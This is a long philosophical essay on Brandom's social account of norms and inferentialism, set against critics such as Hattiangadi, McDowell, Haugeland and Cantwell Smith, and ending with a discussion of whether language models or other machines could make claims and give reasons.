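Brandom holds instead that norms are implicit in what people do when they treat performances, their own and other people's, as correct or incorrect. In one of his examples, the members of a community without a language beat anyone who enters a hut without a leaf from a certain tree. Nobody has formulated a rule about leaves, but by beating people who enter without one, the members treat doing so as wrong.

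A person has a normative status, such as being entitled to enter, because others attribute it to her. Attributing it means taking a practical attitude towards her, which at first consists in being disposed to punish or reward her. Later, the punishment can itself be a change of status. An offender might lose his right to attend a festival, for instance, without anyone touching him. Likewise, a speaker whose claims keep failing loses credibility, and others stop using what she says as a premise.

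It matters whose attitudes these are. Kripke's solution to his puzzle was that the woman counts as meaning plus if her answers agree with those of her community. Brandom rejects this because only the individual members of a community assess anyone, and they disagree. Deciding who belongs to the community and who speaks for it already requires norms. Also, if the community's verdict were final, whatever seemed right to the community would be right, and the distinction Kripke was looking for between seeming right and being right would disappear again, this time for the whole group. Brandom prefers what he calls I-thou relations, in which individuals assess one another, as Mina and Tom did.

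This arrangement helps with Kripke's case. Salis (2018), in *Conversation with Robert Brandom*, records Brandom's distinction between deliberating, when a person works out what to do, and assessing, when someone judges what she did. Critics of the idea that meaning is normative often object that anyone who broke the norm would simply mean something else. Brandom answers that an assessor can hold the tired woman to the rules for plus even though her dispositions no longer fit them.

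In *Constructing Commitment*, Kiesselbach (2012) says that Brandom finds in Kant a test for whether the assessor is using the right standard. An assessor may say that someone has failed to meet her own commitment if she could be brought to see the failure, or if something like tiredness explains it. If she persistently and calmly rejects the charge, the assessor has probably misread her. So if someone shows the woman her missing carry in the morning and she says "Oh yes", the mistake was hers.

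### Rules as limits

Peregrin explains in more detail than Brandom how an unwritten rule can exist. Suppose an anthropologist wonders whether a community has a rule against eating the chief's food. She can look for three things: people avoid the food, they punish those who don't, and, if they can talk about it, they say that one should avoid it. Any of these may be missing. For example, if nobody ever touches the food, there will be nobody to punish. But they cannot all be missing, and the best evidence is usually the punishing and correcting, because regular behavior alone doesn't show that there is a rule. Stones also fall regularly.

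Peregrin also thinks that Kripke's example has misled philosophers about what rules do. In arithmetic the rule dictates every answer, and if all rules worked that way, it would be hard to see how spontaneous talk could follow rules. Rules of inference mostly forbid things. Someone who says that Fido is a dog need not add that Fido is an animal, but she mustn't deny it. Peregrin says that speakers "bounce off" such rules, and that these limits make new actions possible, as the rules of chess make it possible to attack a king.

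Critics doubt that correctness of this kind involves any real obligation. Hattiangadi remarks that the right answer to a question may be one that a person ought not to give, for instance if it would incriminate an innocent friend. Peregrin replies that obligations often conflict and that the weightier one takes precedence here. Paul Boghossian objects that a word's meaning obliges people to use it in a certain way only if they want to speak the language. Peregrin accepts this as a description from outside. But a speaker who tells another "You can't call that a spider" is correcting him, and so backing the rule herself.

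Peregrin admits that in a thin sense the attitudes are dispositions too, but argues that they are more dependable ones. It is hard to specify when a person who sees a spider will say "This is a spider", whereas nearly everyone will balk if somebody says it of a car. This makes the attitudes easier to detect but no less open to gerrymandering, since a finite history of balking fits many rules, just as a finite history of adding does. Anything that takes Peregrin's account beyond regularism must therefore come from the participants' own endorsement of the rules.

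### Does assessing already take thought?

Hattiangadi argues that Brandom runs into one or the other of the two problems he set out to avoid. She imagines two members of a community that has no concepts yet. John points at something and makes the sounds "That's red". Emma notices and becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances but not others, and one day she does. He may have broken a commitment to say that the thing is not blue, or a commitment to say that it is not "grue", a word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Her punishments fit both, so by Brandom's own argument there is no fact about which commitment she attributed to him. It would seem to settle the matter if Emma could think "He said it wasn't blue", but she would then already have a thought with content, which is what Brandom wanted to explain, and we would still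 need to know what makes her own grasp of "blue" correct.

Gideon Rosen objected in 1997 that attributing a status cannot come before having it. In a comparison quoted by Kiesselbach, he said it is true but useless to say that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer. Allan Gibbard's work suggests another form of the worry. He agrees with Brandom that claims about meaning are normative, but he explains the judgement that someone ought to do something as a kind of planning. If assessing John involves planning how to respond to him, Emma needs something very like thought before she can assess anyone.

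Money looks like a counterexample, because a banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable. *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status* applies Brandom's approach to paper money as well as to meaning. Hattiangadi replies that people who accept banknotes already have beliefs and expectations, which can explain why money has value but not how beliefs and expectations get their contents.

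Peregrin denies that the earliest attitudes were judgements. He likens them to the skilled, unreflective adjustments that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus describes, in which a person responds to a felt tension without representing any standard. Someone who finds a stranger standing too close in a lift shifts away, and the stranger shifts too, but neither needs to think about distance. This is a fair reply to the charge that correcting always requires a thought, but it doesn't explain what the shifting is supposed to correct.

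Kiesselbach addresses the circularity directly. In his version, Emma corrects John, others correct her corrections, and she corrects theirs, until their responses converge. A philosopher who says that Emma was right to object to "blue" is adding another correction, not describing the process from outside. On this view, we use words like "correct" and "rule" to adjust our responses to one another's, and the circularity is in this shared practice, not in the explanation of it.

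That is a good account of what people do with the word "correct". It does not show how norms could arise among creatures that had none, because people's converging dispositions fit as many rules as one person's dispositions do. Brandom can accept this, because he says that he is not trying to reduce norms to anything else and that norms always rest on further norms. Hattiangadi finds this defence hard to reconcile with Brandom's stated aim of meeting Wittgenstein's challenge, and with his insistence, in a 1997 reply, that our ancestors could treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect before they could talk.

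The concession also weakens the case for the social claim. If other people's assessments depend on norms too, Kripke's puzzle doesn't show, as it seemed to, that only other people could supply the difference between right and wrong. Brandom then needs a separate reason for bringing in a second person.

### Can a person hold herself to account?

Wittgenstein says that when a man keeps a private diary of his sensations, whatever seems right to him will be right. Brandom generalises the point by arguing that if a person could change what her commitment required whenever she liked, she would not be committed to anything, so someone else must have a say in what it requires.

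Suppose a castaway scratches crosses on trees to mark their fruit as safe to eat. A month later she eats from a marked tree, becomes violently ill, and scratches the cross out. She seems to have corrected her own mistake. Brandom could object that she was free to decide instead that the cross had only ever meant "tastes sweet". That is true, but a village could reinterpret its own marks in the same way. Simon Blackburn made this reply to Kripke in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984), arguing that a community is no better placed than an individual considered at different times.

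Brandom's later work moves some way in this direction. He compares the users of a concept to judges in a common-law system, who must follow earlier decisions and whose own decisions bind later judges and are open to their criticism. Kiesselbach notes that attitudes can then be assessed against past attitudes, perhaps including those of one's own former self. The castaway is like a court with a single judge, which is a bad way to run a court but might still count as one.

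The argument seems to establish that a thinker needs some way to find her own judgements mistaken. Other people provide this far more reliably than her later self does, since they have different information and less interest in excusing her mistakes. A defender of Brandom will add that the castaway learned from other people how to judge before the shipwreck. This describes how humans come to think, but it leaves open whether a creature could come to think in some other way.

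### Can everyone be wrong?

Brandom denies that a community's agreement decides what is correct. If it did, the many people who for centuries counted whales as fish would have been right until opinion shifted. On his account, people keep score from their own points of view, so a zoologist can say that everybody was wrong about whales.

But suppose that everyone who ever lives accepts a false claim about the interior of some distant star. No scorekeeper will ever count it as a mistake. Brandom can say that each person understands what it would be for everyone to be mistaken, but the facts about the star are what make them mistaken. Jürgen Habermas doubted that an account built on social practice could secure this much objectivity, and Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, calls his scepticism understandable.

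### Infants and apes

The most obvious difficulty for the social claim is that babies and animals appear to think. In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call gave great apes a choice of two cups, one of which contained food. When he shook only the empty cup, which made no sound, the apes as a group tended to choose the other one. Control tests suggested that they were not just avoiding silent cups or following a cue they had learned during the study. They seem to have reasoned that food in the shaken cup would have rattled, even though nobody had asked them for their reasons.

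As a pragmatist, Brandom usually distrusts sharp distinctions, but he told Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, that the line between sapience and its absence is sharp. He accepts that some primates behave in norm-governed ways, and credits the psychologist Michael Tomasello with showing it. A troop might ignore an animal that has given false alarms, treating its calls as no good. But to count as sapient, its members would also have to distinguish being committed to a claim from being entitled to it, treat one commitment as bringing others with it, and pass entitlement from one animal to another by testimony. Brandom sees no evidence that any non-human primate keeps track of all this, and reports that Tomasello agreed.

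According to Brandom, Tomasello agreed that chimpanzees' communication falls short of language. This doesn't imply that chimpanzees don't think. In *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014), Tomasello argues that great apes represent situations, draw simple inferences about causes and other animals' intentions, and monitor their own decisions. In his view, shared activity transformed a kind of thinking that already existed.

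Brandom leaves some room for stages. In his lectures, he ranks concepts by what a creature can do with them, and each level presupposes the ones below. Labels and descriptions come first, followed by the ability to use a description without asserting it, as in "If the berries are red, leave them". The highest level is the ability to see that "Ann admires Ann" and "Bob admires Bob" share a pattern that "Ann admires Bob" lacks. He recommends that psychologists who study children and apes ask which of these abilities their subjects have. But he told Salis that the change language brings cannot be understood "from below", by examining what speakers share with other animals.

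Children start enforcing norms early. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game and then had a puppet play it wrongly. The children protested, and the three-year-olds were more likely than the two-year-olds to tell the puppet how the game should be played. This fits Brandom's and Peregrin's view that norms exist in acts of correction. But these children could already talk, so the experiment cannot show whether correcting comes before thinking or depends on it.

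Brandom could respond to Call's apes by reserving the word "thought" for states that a creature can be asked to justify. Part of the dispute would then be verbal, and the rest would be about whether there is any fact about what the apes took to be the case. An inferentialist can fairly ask whether an ape concluded that the food was in the other cup, or only that the other cup was the one to reach for. Still, the apes' choices depended on what the silence ruled out, unlike the responses of the parrot or the thermostat. The evidence fits a narrower thesis better, that creatures must exchange reasons to make claims and be responsible for them, but can work things out without doing either.

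### Arguing with other people

Psychology seems to offer some support for the social view. In "Why Do Humans Reason?" (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved to help people persuade one another and judge one another's arguments, and that this explains why people are so poor at finding fault with their own. Mercier later tested part of this with Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall (2016). They asked people to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers, and then to evaluate what were presented as other people's arguments, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another rejected the argument they had given a few minutes before. They were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

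People can do much better on reasoning problems when they discuss them. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, a person sees four cards showing, for instance, E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. She must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave a version of the task to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9 per cent got it right, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six who discussed it. They attributed the improvement to reasoning together rather than to imitation or pressure to conform.

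These results concern how to get people to reason *well*, so they neither support nor undermine Brandom's claim, which is about what it takes to reason at all. The students who worked alone and chose E and 4 were still reasoning, though badly, and a few others working alone found the right answer. If the groups had done worse than the individuals, Brandom could have kept his theory, since he could still say that the students' answers were right or wrong only because the students belonged to a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Mercier and Sperber think that animals make inferences all the time, and they trace only the producing and judging of explicit reasons to life with other people.

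## What makes an exchange of reasons answer to the world?

In Moshman and Geil's experiment, groups of students worked out by argument which two cards to turn over, but they had to look at the backs to learn whether the rule was true. A long-standing objection to inferentialism is that it leaves out this second step. If a claim gets its content from its relations to other claims, the objection goes, a community could make, challenge and withdraw claims without saying anything about the world.

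Suppose two prisoners in neighbouring cells invent a game. Anyone who taps "blim" on the wall is committed to "tove", and "tove" is incompatible with "grell", so a player committed to both must withdraw one. The prisoners might become expert at the game and keep strict score, but neither would ever tell the other anything. Their rules would fit more than one subject matter, like the matching patterns of talk about cats and pharmacies.

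Brandom takes this worry seriously and traces it to Kant. René Descartes asked how anyone can know that things are as they seem. Kant, as Brandom reads him in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning* (2016), asked what makes it possible for things to seem any way at all, that is, for a thought to be correct or incorrect depending on its object. The prisoners can't raise Descartes's question about "blim", because nothing outside the game would make it true or false.

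### Entries and exits

Part of Brandom's reply, which follows Sellars, is that perception leads into the exchange of reasons and action leads out of it. A cook who sees smoke coming from the oven says that the roast is burning, without inferring this from anything she has said before. She concludes that she ought to turn the oven off, and then she turns it off.

Entries and exits would change the prisoners' game. Suppose they tap "blim" when they see the chief warder through the hatch, "tove" when they hear anyone's footsteps and "grell" when the corridor is empty. Suppose also that each hides his digging spoon as soon as he is committed to "tove". Each prisoner can now learn about the corridor from the other's taps. A prisoner can also be wrong in a way the two cannot settle by playing on, because "grell" is a mistake if a warder is in the corridor, even when both accept it.

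Brandom agrees with Sellars that a language could not consist only of direct reports. He argues that unless some claims can be the conclusions of inferences, no claim has the kind of content that could make it evidence for another.

Brandom's strong inferentialism includes entries and exits, unlike hyperinferentialism, which explains meaning only by connections among sentences. Brandom also describes a weak version, which holds only that a sentence's inferential connections are necessary for its meaning, so the sentence would mean something different if certain inferences were not correct. He thinks nobody should dispute this. Even a philosopher who explains meaning in terms of representation will agree that what "donkey" represents makes it correct to infer that a donkey is a mammal.

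These versions lead to different verdicts on machines, assuming for now that a machine's steps from one sentence to another count as inferences. Weak inferentialism can only rule a system out. For a hyperinferentialist, a model trained on text alone has the right kind of material. Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa have drawn on this version to interpret language models. By Brandom's own standard, the text-only model falls short with the word "red", because it never applies the word to anything it sees or acts on it by picking out the red wire. It does better with "therefore" and "prime number", whose use is mostly inferential. It also has a few entries and exits of its own, since it can report that a question is in French, undertake to answer in French, and do so.

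The case of people blind from birth makes the verdict on "red" less secure. A blind woman has never reported a colour by looking, but she can say that ripe tomatoes are red, and other people can hold her to it. Brandom can explain this because the rules that govern her use of "red" include the rules for reporting it, and she relies on sighted people to make the reports. A defender of the text-only model could say that the model relies on sighted people too. But the blind woman touches and eats tomatoes, so she relies on others for only some of her entries, whereas the model relies on them for nearly all. Deferring to other people is also a move in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and only a system that already takes part in that game can make it.

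A model that accepts images has entries for colour and shape. Given a photograph of a traffic light, it can report that the light is red and, unlike the parrot, add that drivers must stop. But somebody else chose the photograph, and the model can't walk round the traffic light to check whether the sun was shining on the lens. A robot might report a red mug on a shelf, reach for it, touch a flat picture of a mug, and withdraw its report. That robot would have all the entries and exits a strong inferentialist could require. A language model running as an agent falls between these cases. When it issues a command and reads the error message, it acts and observes the result, but only inside a computer.

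### Saying what someone is talking about

Entries and exits link the game to the world through causes, but every report has many causes. When a walker says "snake", the causes include an object on the path, the light reflected from it and the activity in his retina. Brandom still has to explain why the claim is about the object rather than the other causes. His explanation starts from belief reports, such as the report that the hunter believed of a horse that it was a deer.

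Suppose that Arjun and Leila are walking at dusk when Arjun stops and says that there is a snake on the path. Leila has a better view and can see that it is a coil of rope. She can report his belief in either of these ways:

- Arjun believes that there is a snake on the path.
- Arjun believes of this rope that it is a snake.

Philosophers call the first report *de dicto* and the second *de re*. In the first, Leila uses words Arjun would accept, and in the second she uses her own words to pick out the object his belief is about. Arjun would deny having any beliefs about a rope, but anyone who hears the *de re* report knows which object to check to find out whether his belief is true.

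For Brandom, when we say what a person is talking about, we relate his claims to what we ourselves believe about the world. He gives the example of a Zoroastrian who believes the Sun is divine. An unbeliever rejects much of what the Zoroastrian would infer from calling something "the Sun", but if he tells her that the Sun is visible, she can learn this about the Sun without accepting that it is divine.

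This kind of report also depends on much agreement. Leila can say that Arjun is wrong about the rope because they agree about the path, the dusk and the long thin thing in front of them. If they agreed about nothing, she would have no grounds for saying that he was talking about the rope. Donald Davidson argued that, in general, we can find someone mistaken only against a background of beliefs that we take to be mostly true. If he was right, a machine whose claims were nearly all wild would not count as having false beliefs about the world, because its claims would not be about anything in particular.

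Brandom explains reasoning before aboutness, but he does not think that people could reason before having thoughts about things. He grants that there is "no inference without reference", so he would say that the prisoners' original game had only the outward form of an exchange of reasons.

People can, however, restate one another's claims without getting beyond a shared story. Two fans of a detective series can do everything that Leila did. One can say of the butler, whom she knows to be the murderer, that her friend believes him to be innocent. If a community had only stories of this kind, its *de re* reports would connect one story with another. Leila's report is about an actual rope because she can see it, so Brandom's case depends on perception.

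### McDowell on experience

John McDowell, Brandom's colleague at Pittsburgh, thinks this account of perception is incomplete. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argued that if the world only causes people's beliefs, it never gives them a reason for any. He imagines a tornado dropping someone in a place from which she has been banished. She can't be blamed for being there, but she still has no right to be. Similarly, if a rope merely triggers Leila's disposition to say "rope", she can't be blamed for saying it, but she has been given no reason to think it true. McDowell compared thought, as described by this kind of account, to something spinning without friction.

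His alternative is that seeing already involves concepts. Leila sees *that* there is a rope on the path, rather than first having a bare sensation and then interpreting it, and what she sees is her reason for saying so. Experience still differs from belief, because she can refuse to believe what she seems to see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length.

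Brandom does not use this idea, and in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) he remarks that "experience" is not one of his words. On his account, the rope causes Leila's report, the report is a commitment, and anyone who regards her as good at spotting ropes will treat her as entitled to it. He discusses chicken-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females and who, in the version philosophers tell, do not know what cues they rely on. If a chicken-sexer is reliable and has the concept of a male, Brandom would count "That one's a male" as an observation, even if male and female chicks look the same to her.

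The example supports McDowell as much as Brandom. If someone asks the chicken-sexer why she put a chick in the left-hand box, she can only say that her hunches are usually right, whereas Leila can say that she sees the rope. Brandom's account treats these as the same kind of answer, but they seem different. Still, a report can be justified without experience behind it. A chicken-sexer who knows she is usually right has a good reason for her claim, of the kind Sellars required when he said that a reporter must know she is reliable.

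The disagreement affects how we judge whether a machine with a camera perceives. If it reports ropes reliably and can reason about them, Brandom has no further question about its perception. McDowell would still ask whether it sees anything, and improving its accuracy would not answer that question.

### Haugeland on objects that resist

A community could have perception of either kind and still refuse to let it count against any of its claims. Astrologers observe where Mars is and advise their clients to postpone a wedding. If the marriage fails anyway, an astrologer can usually find a reading of the chart that made the failure inevitable. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis published in 2006, Haugeland says that scientists, unlike astrologers, put their theories at risk. He also thinks that asking how anything can be about anything amounts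 to asking how people can be right or wrong in a way that depends on the things themselves.

Haugeland worked out his answer in *Having Thought* (1998). Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains it with the example of a person who takes a distant animal for a deer, walks up to it and finds a cow. These two findings conflict only if she also holds that deer do not turn into cows. Haugeland calls the ability to recognise deer and cows a mundane skill, and the ability to tell whether such findings fit together a constitutive skill. The standards she applies with her constitutive skills rule out most of the combinations of findings she can imagine. So when several findings from close up agree with one another and conflict with the one from a distance, she has grounds for saying that she was wrong about the animal.

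The animal can show her to be wrong only if she can also recognise a forbidden result when it happens and insists on the standard. A doctor whose thermometer only went up to 37 degrees would never find a fever. And if she gave up the standard whenever it caused trouble, for example by concluding that this deer had turned into a cow, she would never have to admit a mistake.

In 2011, neutrinos sent from Geneva to a laboratory in central Italy seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. According to the theory of relativity, this cannot happen. The physicists neither ignored the result nor abandoned relativity, and after months of checking they traced the problem to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Haugeland would call this ordinary responsibility, which he describes as "giving a damn" about whether theory and observation agree.

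Sometimes the checks keep failing. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allowed. They looked for an undiscovered planet that would explain it and never found one, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the shift with a new theory of gravity. Haugeland thinks science also requires a deeper responsibility, a readiness to face having to give up a whole way of understanding things. He takes the idea from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific crises and Martin Heidegger's account of authenticity. Not every scientist needs it all the time, but he says some people must have it sometimes.

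This account differs from Brandom's on whether someone can be corrected without other people. The castaway who crossed out her mark after eating the fruit had nobody to correct her, and for Brandom that made it doubtful whether she had made a mistake at all. Haugeland can say that the fruit showed her to be wrong, because she insisted that a cross meant safe to eat and refused to change its meaning to avoid the error. Other people may still be needed in harder cases. The neutrino team published its result partly so that outsiders would look for the error, but they could help only because they too were prepared to accept whatever the neutrinos turned out to do.

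Jackman thinks that Haugeland does not go far enough. On Haugeland's account, standards can show that findings are mistaken but can never be mistaken themselves. They can only become unworkable, in which case people stop using them and the objects they defined disappear too. To show why this is odd, Jackman borrows a well-known philosophical example in which people discover that all the things they have been calling cats have always been robots. If being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland has to say that there never were any cats. Most people would say that there were cats and that everyone had been wrong about them.

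Jackman finds a similar problem with Haugeland's account of belief. Haugeland holds that rationality is the standard for having beliefs, as the rules of chess are the standard for being a rook. On his view, when we cannot explain away a person's irrationality, we should stop attributing beliefs to her. But almost everyone has some inconsistent beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs.

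Brandom's *de re* reports let a zoologist say that our ancestors believed of whales that they were fish, and so count the old standard for whales as a mistake without denying that people were talking about whales. Haugeland explains why a speaker should concede when the whale turns out to have lungs, which Brandom mostly takes for granted. The two accounts fit together well if the standards are open to correction along with everything else, and Jackman recommends developing Haugeland's account in roughly this direction.

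### Why computers "don't give a damn"

Haugeland applied the idea of caring to machines long before he worked out his theory of objects. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing programs that were supposed to understand stories, and he argued that readers follow stories about guilt or folly because they care about what sort of people they are themselves. His later theory extends this complaint beyond stories. If a system prints two incompatible findings and carries on, untroubled by the clash, then no object can show it to be wrong.

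In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland argues that computers can't care. He says people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer has to run whichever program has the highest priority, as long as the code is well formed. He calls it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule.

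That is not much of an answer, and his remarks on another argument suggest a better reply than the one he dismisses. John Searle had argued that a computer could not understand Chinese, because a man who knew no Chinese could follow the same program by hand. Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss this too, and Haugeland objects that nobody supposed the part of the machine that follows the instructions would understand Chinese; they hoped the whole system would. Similarly, a processor cannot decline an instruction, just as a neuron cannot decline to fire, but it doesn't follow that a system made of processors cannot decline a request. Language models do refuse some requests. Haugeland could say that they refuse only because their developers trained them to, but people also learn from others what to refuse, so he would need to explain what makes the human case different.

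A more recent article, *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), applies Haugeland's early essay to language models and argues that understanding is possible only for something that gives a damn. It follows Haugeland in rejecting an additive approach, on which a language model might have most of what understanding takes and lack only the caring, which engineers could add later. On the transformative approach, caring changes what it is to use language, so a model that doesn't care lacks the other parts of understanding too.

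Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist influenced by Haugeland, made the idea central to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguished reckoning from judgement. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he describes reckoning as the kind of calculative rationality at which computers excel. A reckoning system can manipulate representations with great skill, but it is not committed to the world being as they represent it. Judgement is deliberation by someone who has that commitment, can distinguish things from her representations of them, and acts responsibly in the situation at hand.

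Smith thought it takes work to see the world as made up of objects. He used the word "registering" for finding the world intelligible in terms of things, properties and relations, and thought early AI researchers had gone wrong by giving their programs a world already divided up. For instance, a program might have a symbol for each cup and each table without having had to find out that there were any cups. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, applies the point to language models, which learn from the writing of people who have already registered the world. Mitchell thinks today's chatbots can talk about their beliefs but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

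Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to deal with judgement, and Mitchell thinks this is still true. She counts medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation as reckoning. She may be right, but this creates a difficulty that Haugeland in particular should have recognised. If a critic classifies every new achievement as reckoning, then, as with the astrologer's chart, nothing could count against the claim that machines lack judgement. To make the claim testable, a defender of Smith has to say what a machine with judgement would do differently.

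### Does thinking require caring?

Smith makes two demands without clearly separating them. He calls judgement "the standard to which human thinking should aspire", which makes it an ideal. He also says that for a system to register an object as an object, the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it". This makes caring a condition of having any thoughts about objects.

Many people make claims without caring whether they are true. A bored pupil might write in an exam that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. Harry Frankfurt, in "On Bullshit", described speakers who want to make the right impression and don't care whether what they say is true. The pupil and the bullshitter have still made claims about the world, which other people can show to be wrong. On Brandom's account, they have taken on commitments whether they care about them or not. So caring about truth can't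 be a condition of making each particular claim.

Claims may still be possible only if some people care whether what they say is true. If nobody had ever cared whether statements about falling objects matched what the objects did, no standard would make the pupil's answer wrong. This is a reasonable way to understand Haugeland's remark that only some people need the deeper responsibility, and only sometimes. But then it is less clear that a machine has to care. The pupil's answer is about gravity partly because other people have worked to get gravity right, and a language model's answer might be about gravity for the same reason. A critic can say that the pupil belongs to the practice and the model is only a tool that its members use. That objection relies on an account of membership, and the bored pupil shows that membership does not depend on caring about everything one says.

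It is also not obvious what caring adds to acting as if one cared. Suppose a computer monitors a bridge, and two of its sensors give incompatible readings of the load. A simple program averages them and reports that the bridge is safe. A better program treats the conflict as a problem, alerts an engineer to check the sensors, and does not certify the bridge in the meantime, even when the manager says he would accept the average. If the sensors work and the conflict persists, the program reports that its model of the bridge must be wrong.

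The better program does much of what Haugeland asks of a scientist. We can also ask whether its responses track the state of the bridge or the manager's wishes. If it would certify the bridge once the manager had expressed displeasure often enough, it is deferring to the manager. Engineers could test for this by varying what the manager wants while keeping the readings the same. Caring in this sense is a pattern of behaviour across many situations, including ones in which giving way would be easier, and a machine could have such a pattern.

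Haugeland and Smith would both say that the engineers care about the bridge and that the program is only a tool they use in caring for it. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* calls the missing element "skin in the game". The program loses nothing if the bridge falls down. A tradition going back to the philosopher Hans Jonas traces such stakes to life itself. A living thing has to keep taking in food and repairing itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it, whatever anybody else thinks. Computers do not maintain themselves in this way.

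Being alive is not enough for the kind of caring at issue. A bacterium has its survival at stake, but it has no standards for bacteria or sugar that it could find to be mistaken. Having a stake can also make judgement worse. A sensible city would prefer a bridge inspector with a secure post to one who will lose her job if the bridge fails its inspection. Smith himself calls judgement "dispassionate". He and Haugeland want people to care about whether they have got things right, and a mathematician may care intensely about this even when the answer will not affect how long or how well she lives.

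A defender of Jonas can reply that the mathematician cares about the proof as part of a life. She has a limited number of years and has spent some of them on this problem, so admitting that the proof fails is a loss for her. This is a plausible account of how creatures like us come to care about truth. To show that a machine would also need a life, the defender would have to show that nothing else could play the same role. A machine could also have limited resources and have to choose how to use them, but it is harder to say whether using them would be a loss for the machine or only for the people who pay for them.

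## Does the account allow, in principle, for a machine that reasons?

In July 2018, Brandom said he saw no reason in principle why electronic computers could not be "discursive creatures", creatures that make claims and give reasons for them. He was answering María José Frápolli, who had asked whether artificial neural networks could deal with conceptual content, in an interview that Frápolli and Wischin published in 2019. Brandom does not require a thinker to give a damn in Haugeland's sense, or to have a life that could go badly.

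OpenAI had released its first GPT model only the month before the interview, so Brandom was talking about computers in general, not today's language models. Other inferentialists have since written about language models, including Ryan Simonelli, who argues that sapience without sentience is possible in them. The logic that Brandom and Hlobil published in 2024 is also relevant, because it deals with a kind of reasoning that Brandom described in the interview as the biggest technical obstacle.

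### Does sapience need sentience?

Frápolli pointed out that the usual way to deny concepts to a computer is to say that it isn't conscious, and that Brandom had already declined to use this argument against the parrot and the thermostat. Brandom agreed. He takes Searle to be arguing that artificial intelligence without sentience makes no sense, and he rejects this because he separates sapience from sentience so sharply. He also doesn't think it matters that computers are not living organisms or that they have on/off switches.

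Distinguishing sapience from awareness does not show that sapience can exist without awareness. Swimming is different from breathing, but nobody swims for long without breathing. Brandom's better argument is his list of what a creature must do to count as sapient, such as telling commitments from entitlements and passing entitlement on by testimony. The list does not include awareness, so a critic who thinks awareness is necessary has to say which item is impossible without it.

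A critic might object that a machine that felt nothing could not be punished. In Brandom's story about the hut and the leaf, the community enforces its first norm with beatings, which work because they hurt. But the machine could still lose its credibility, and Brandom counts this kind of change in status as a punishment too. Perhaps our ancestors needed to feel pain to get norms started, but it doesn't follow that everyone who joins the practice later must feel it.

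### Could a machine join our practice?

Brandom sees no reason in principle why a computer could not take part in our practices, using words that people have already made meaningful. He finds it a much more challenging question whether a group of computers, or of programs inside one machine, could give content to the messages they send one another without any interaction with us, but he sees no reason in principle why that should be impossible either.

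A machine that joined our practice would borrow its meanings from us, but children do the same, so borrowing does not by itself rule out understanding. A girl learning English does nothing to make "copper" mean copper, and when she calls a coin copper she commits herself to its melting at a temperature that other people discovered. An encyclopedia also borrows its meanings, but the girl differs from it because other people can challenge what she says and she can learn to answer them.

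Brandom says computers are already "second-class members" of our community, because people use them to extend their own senses and treat them as reporters. Suppose a program examines X-rays and prints that a child's wrist is fractured. A doctor can use this as a premise when she decides to order a cast. But if a colleague objects that the dark line is only a growth plate, the doctor has to defend the claim or drop it, because the program can do neither.

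To be a full member, the program would have to recognise that the colleague's remark counts against "fractured". It could then defend its report, perhaps by pointing to a break in the outer edge of the bone, or withdraw it along with any recommendation of a cast. It would also have to keep score on the doctors, so that it could object if one of them said something incompatible with the X-ray. A program that only prints its finding is closer to the photocell to which Brandom compares the parrot, and it doesn't seem to qualify for any class of membership.

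Frápolli suggested that computers already have some of what is needed to reason. A program determines which steps it may take next, and these permissions look a little like entitlements. Networked computers can work out which sources are reliable, and they recognise the authority of a programmer who has the right password. Brandom did not discuss these suggestions one by one, but the password is a poor model of authority in his sense. It lets the programmer change the system whatever her reasons are, whereas she loses her entitlement to a claim if there is a good enough reason against it.

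### Could machines give their own messages meaning?

Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots starts with meaningless signals. After some weeks, the robots regularly send "zug" when an aisle is blocked, and the robots that receive it take a different route. So far "zug" is a useful label, like the parrot's squawk.

The signal "zug" would be more like a claim if the robots also treated it as having consequences. For instance, a robot that accepted "zug" about aisle 4 might reject any signal that a delivery was coming through that aisle. The robots would also have to distinguish commitment from entitlement. If one robot had a faulty camera, the others might stop relying on its "zug" but still hold it responsible for sending the signal. A second robot that had passed the signal on would have to withdraw it when the first was discredited, unless the second robot had seen the blockage itself.

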